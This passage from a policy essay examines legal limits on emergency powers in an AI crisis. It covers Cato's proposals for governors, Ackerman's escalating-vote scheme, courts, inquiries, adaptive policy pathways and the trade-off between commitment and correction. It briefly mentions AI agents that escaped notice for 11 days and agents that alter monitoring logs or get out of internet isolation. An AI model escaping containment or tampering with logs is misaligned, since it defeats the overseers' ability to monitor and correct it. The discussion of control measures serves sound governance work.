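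An order to pause AI development could give the government exclusive access to the best model if it stopped every company but exempted officials. The law could prevent this by letting officials test a paused model but not use it for anything else. Developers could help by training their systems to refuse those other uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if a president's order might conflict with the Constitution.

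### Cato's proposals for AI emergencies

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limiting state governors' emergency powers in an AI crisis. Many state laws, written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, define a disaster as almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring one, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato wants legislatures to decide which of these powers apply to AI before anyone is tempted to abuse them.

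Its proposals would work as follows.

1. A governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety wouldn't be enough, and neither would a company's own warning if nobody outside had examined it.
2. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
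3. Even an approved declaration would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
4. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as taking over property.

Cato argues that none of this would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis, but requiring independent findings probably would. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its escaped agents in July, and an outside body would usually start later and know less. A legislature could solve this by letting the governor act for 72 hours on a company's warning or an official's judgement, and requiring an independent finding only for longer action.

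### What the states did after COVID-19

Cato bases its argument partly on the pandemic, when governors closed businesses and restricted gatherings, sometimes for many months. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. In 2021, legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit governors' powers, according to Reason. Cato supports many of these limits but regrets that they came after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms reactive and partisan.

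*Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) argues that many state restrictions on governors' emergency powers went too far. Fifteen states passed restrictions, and together with Michigan they contain about 43% of the US population. Some emergency declarations now expire after only ten days. Schwab imagines tornadoes in Kentucky damaging a dam above thousands of homes. The governor's disaster orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature meets only part of the year. If it couldn't or wouldn't reconvene, the state's response would stall, and federal aid might stall too.

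Schwab used to be the top lawyer for Pennsylvania's government, so he isn't neutral in disputes between governors and legislatures. He also leaves open, for future research, whether the new limits have made emergency responses worse. But he usefully distinguishes limits that make a governor answerable from limits that disable the response. He would have the legislature meet automatically when a governor declares an emergency, require more reporting, and let legislators change a particular order without ending the whole emergency.

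Automatic sessions would fit well with Cato's 14-day limit. Congress took 18 days to pass the 2008 bank rescue, although approving an existing declaration is simpler than writing a new law. If legislators are already on their way to the capital on the first day, the declaration is less likely to lapse for lack of a vote.

### Ackerman's escalator

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) suggested a "supermajoritarian escalator", which lets the executive act alone at first and then requires more support for each renewal. He was writing about terrorist attacks, after which frightened governments detain many innocent people. He thought such attacks rarely threaten a democracy's survival, and that the greater danger is a government that becomes too strong in the long run.

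| Period | Support needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature isn't sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | Majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

At the last stage, 21 of the 100 US senators could end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to make leaders more moderate from the start, since they know they will soon need their opponents' votes. The scheme also lets legislators who don't want to seem weak vote for the emergency when everyone is frightened, then vote against a later renewal and point to their record. To prevent the government from simply declaring a new emergency, the threshold would fall only gradually after the old one ended.

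He took some inspiration from the Roman Republic, where the consuls could appoint a dictator for at most six months but couldn't appoint themselves. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, he writes, and none broke the time limit. Sulla and Caesar later took the title without accepting the limit, and by then nobody was strong enough to enforce it.

In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) argued that the diagnosis in Ackerman's later book on the subject rules out Ackerman's own remedy. One such difficulty is that a legislature frightened enough to grant dangerous powers may also be frightened enough to renew them with an 80% vote, or to repeal the escalating vote requirement if it is only an ordinary law. Congress has waived its own pay-as-you-go spending cuts for much weaker reasons.

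A further problem for AI is that the escalator depends on an emergency becoming less serious with time. That is a reasonable assumption after a single bombing, but during a takeoff the fifth month could be more dangerous than the first. If 65% of legislators steadily supported a pause, it would end after a little over four months, when the threshold reached 70%, whether or not anyone had made the models safe. As the threshold rose, AI companies would also need to persuade fewer legislators to end the pause. And if a separate incident happened just after an emergency had ended at the 80% stage, the government would need almost the same support to respond again.

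These drawbacks are easier to accept when the power is dangerous in itself. Ackerman designed the escalator mainly for the power to imprison people without the usual evidence. A legislature could use it for AI powers that affect the public directly, such as taking over networks or restricting what people may publish, but require only a simple majority to renew a pause in large training runs.

### Courts and inquiries

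Courts can end an abuse sooner than a legislature can, but they often avoid deciding whether an emergency exists. They are more willing to decide whether a law allows a particular measure. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs because the law he had used did not allow them. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the Problem of Emergency Powers* compares this with Michigan, where Governor Gretchen Whitmer had lost her case over the 1945 law. Both leaders then pursued the same goals under other laws. A court can therefore stop one use of a power without ending the policy. An AI emergency law could state which older powers it replaces, so that officials who lose in court can't immediately reimpose the measure through, for example, an export-control letter.

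Judges also need evidence. Diamond wants them to examine emergency actions more closely, through hearings and wider access to documents, when the government seems to be acting in bad faith. In an AI case, much of the evidence would be logs and test results that few judges could interpret without an independent expert.

An inquiry after an emergency can change how the next one is handled. Ackerman would require an inquiry after every emergency, with an opposition chair, an opposition majority and a public report within a year. During the emergency, opposition members would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee it, with full access to government documents. Opposition control would make it harder for a government to dismiss its investigators, as happened with the Cyber Safety Review Board. But a year is too long in a takeoff, because if research were running at ten times the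 recent pace, the report would miss ten years' worth of progress at that earlier pace. A short report after 30 days, followed by the full one, would be more useful.

### Planning when to switch

Expiry dates and inquiries make people reconsider a measure but don't determine what should replace it. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues published a method for planning replacements, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and applied it to water management in the Rhine delta.

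1. Planners list the measures they could take and work out when each would stop being good enough. A dyke of a certain height, for example, no longer gives the required protection once the sea has risen by a certain amount. They call this an adaptation tipping point.
2. They work out which measures could follow each one, and draw the possible sequences as a map like that of an underground railway, with stations where people can change lines.
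3. They choose the first measures, along with anything needed to keep the later routes open, such as land for a wider dyke.
4. They decide which signals to watch and what reading means that it is time to switch. The signal has to come early enough to build the next measure before the old one fails.

The method does not require anyone to predict the year in which the sea will reach a given level, which makes it attractive for AI, where people disagree by decades about dates. It also offers a practical way to keep options open. A plan for an AI company might include the following stages.

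| Measure in force | Make it stricter if | Relax it if |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents' activity logs | Agents can alter the logs | A simpler check catches the same problems |
| Keeping the most capable agents off the internet | An agent gets out anyway | Outside testers try for a month and can't make the agents misbehave |
| Pausing large training runs | Models keep improving quickly without them | The company has fixed the fault and outsiders have tested the repair, or the alarm proves false |

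Emergency plans usually cover the middle column in much more detail than the last one. Filling in both at the same time, before anyone has a stake in the outcome, makes it easier to end a measure without a dispute.

The method suits sea-level rise better than a takeoff, because the sea rises slowly and people have measured it for a long time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each measure works for 240 days at the recent pace of AI research and its replacement takes 60 days to set up. That leaves plenty of time to replace each measure. At ten times the pace, each measure works for only 24 days but its replacement still takes 60, so it arrives 36 days late even if work on it starts on the first day. The company would have to build the later measures before it needed any of them. The plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a signal, so the problem of commitment remains.

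### Commitment against correction

Anything that makes a commitment hard to abandon also makes it hard to correct. An outside signature, a long notice period or a two-thirds vote will hold back both an executive who wants to escape a sensible promise and one who has found out that the promise was a mistake. Nobody can design a requirement that only people with good reasons can meet, because they often look the same from outside as people with bad ones.

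One way to reduce the conflict is to commit firmly to a short first step and make everything after it easy to revise. The freedom to cancel is least useful at the start of a crisis, when people know little and are under great pressure, and becomes more useful two weeks later, when they know more.

Suppose an alarm has a 30% chance of being real (all figures here are invented). A real danger requires a six-month pause and does 400 units of harm without one. Pausing does 10 units of harm a month, or 5 over two weeks. After two weeks, officials can recognise every false alarm, but they wrongly end one needed pause in ten. If they are free to cancel on the first day, pressure makes them do so half the time.

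| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No pause | 120 |
| Free to cancel from the first day | 76 |
| Six months, no cancelling | 60 |
| Two weeks, no cancelling, then review | 32 |

The short commitment is by far the best option here. It keeps nearly all the protection of the six-month pause and avoids most of the harm from false alarms.

This approach stops working if the first step does permanent harm. If every two-week response also destroyed something worth more than 88 units, doing nothing would be better. Deleting a dangerous model's only copy would do permanent harm, and so would giving one official sole control of the most capable systems. Sometimes there is a reversible substitute. For example, investigators could store the model offline and divide the access keys among several institutions, which would stop the model from running without destroying it. If there is no substitute, people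 should prepare the step but leave the final decision open, even though they may then decide too late.

The short commitment also fails if the danger resumes when it expires. The example assumes that officials extend nine out of ten pauses that are still needed. If a divided legislature had to vote for every extension, it might let far more lapse. If more than about 37% of the needed pauses lapsed, the rigid six-month pause would be better. The resumed work could even be more dangerous than the original work, because companies might have used the pause to install new chips and plan larger training runs.

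A measure with a fixed end date could expire while the models are still dangerous. Keeping it in force until someone proves the models safe would prevent that, but such proof may never come, and the measure would then continue indefinitely, like the emergencies that presidents renew every year. It would be better for the measure to become milder by default. If a training pause ran out without a vote, companies could resume smaller runs, but they would have to keep their most capable agents off the internet and give outside testers access. If the danger persisted, the legislature could write an ordinary law while these limits were in force.

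The rule could also shift the burden of proof over time. For the first three months, a company that wanted to restart would have to show that it could do so safely. After that, the government would have to show that the danger was still there. If the danger was real but too hard to demonstrate, the pause would end too soon. People who mainly fear losing control of AI will therefore want the burden to shift later than people who mainly fear a government that never gives up its powers.
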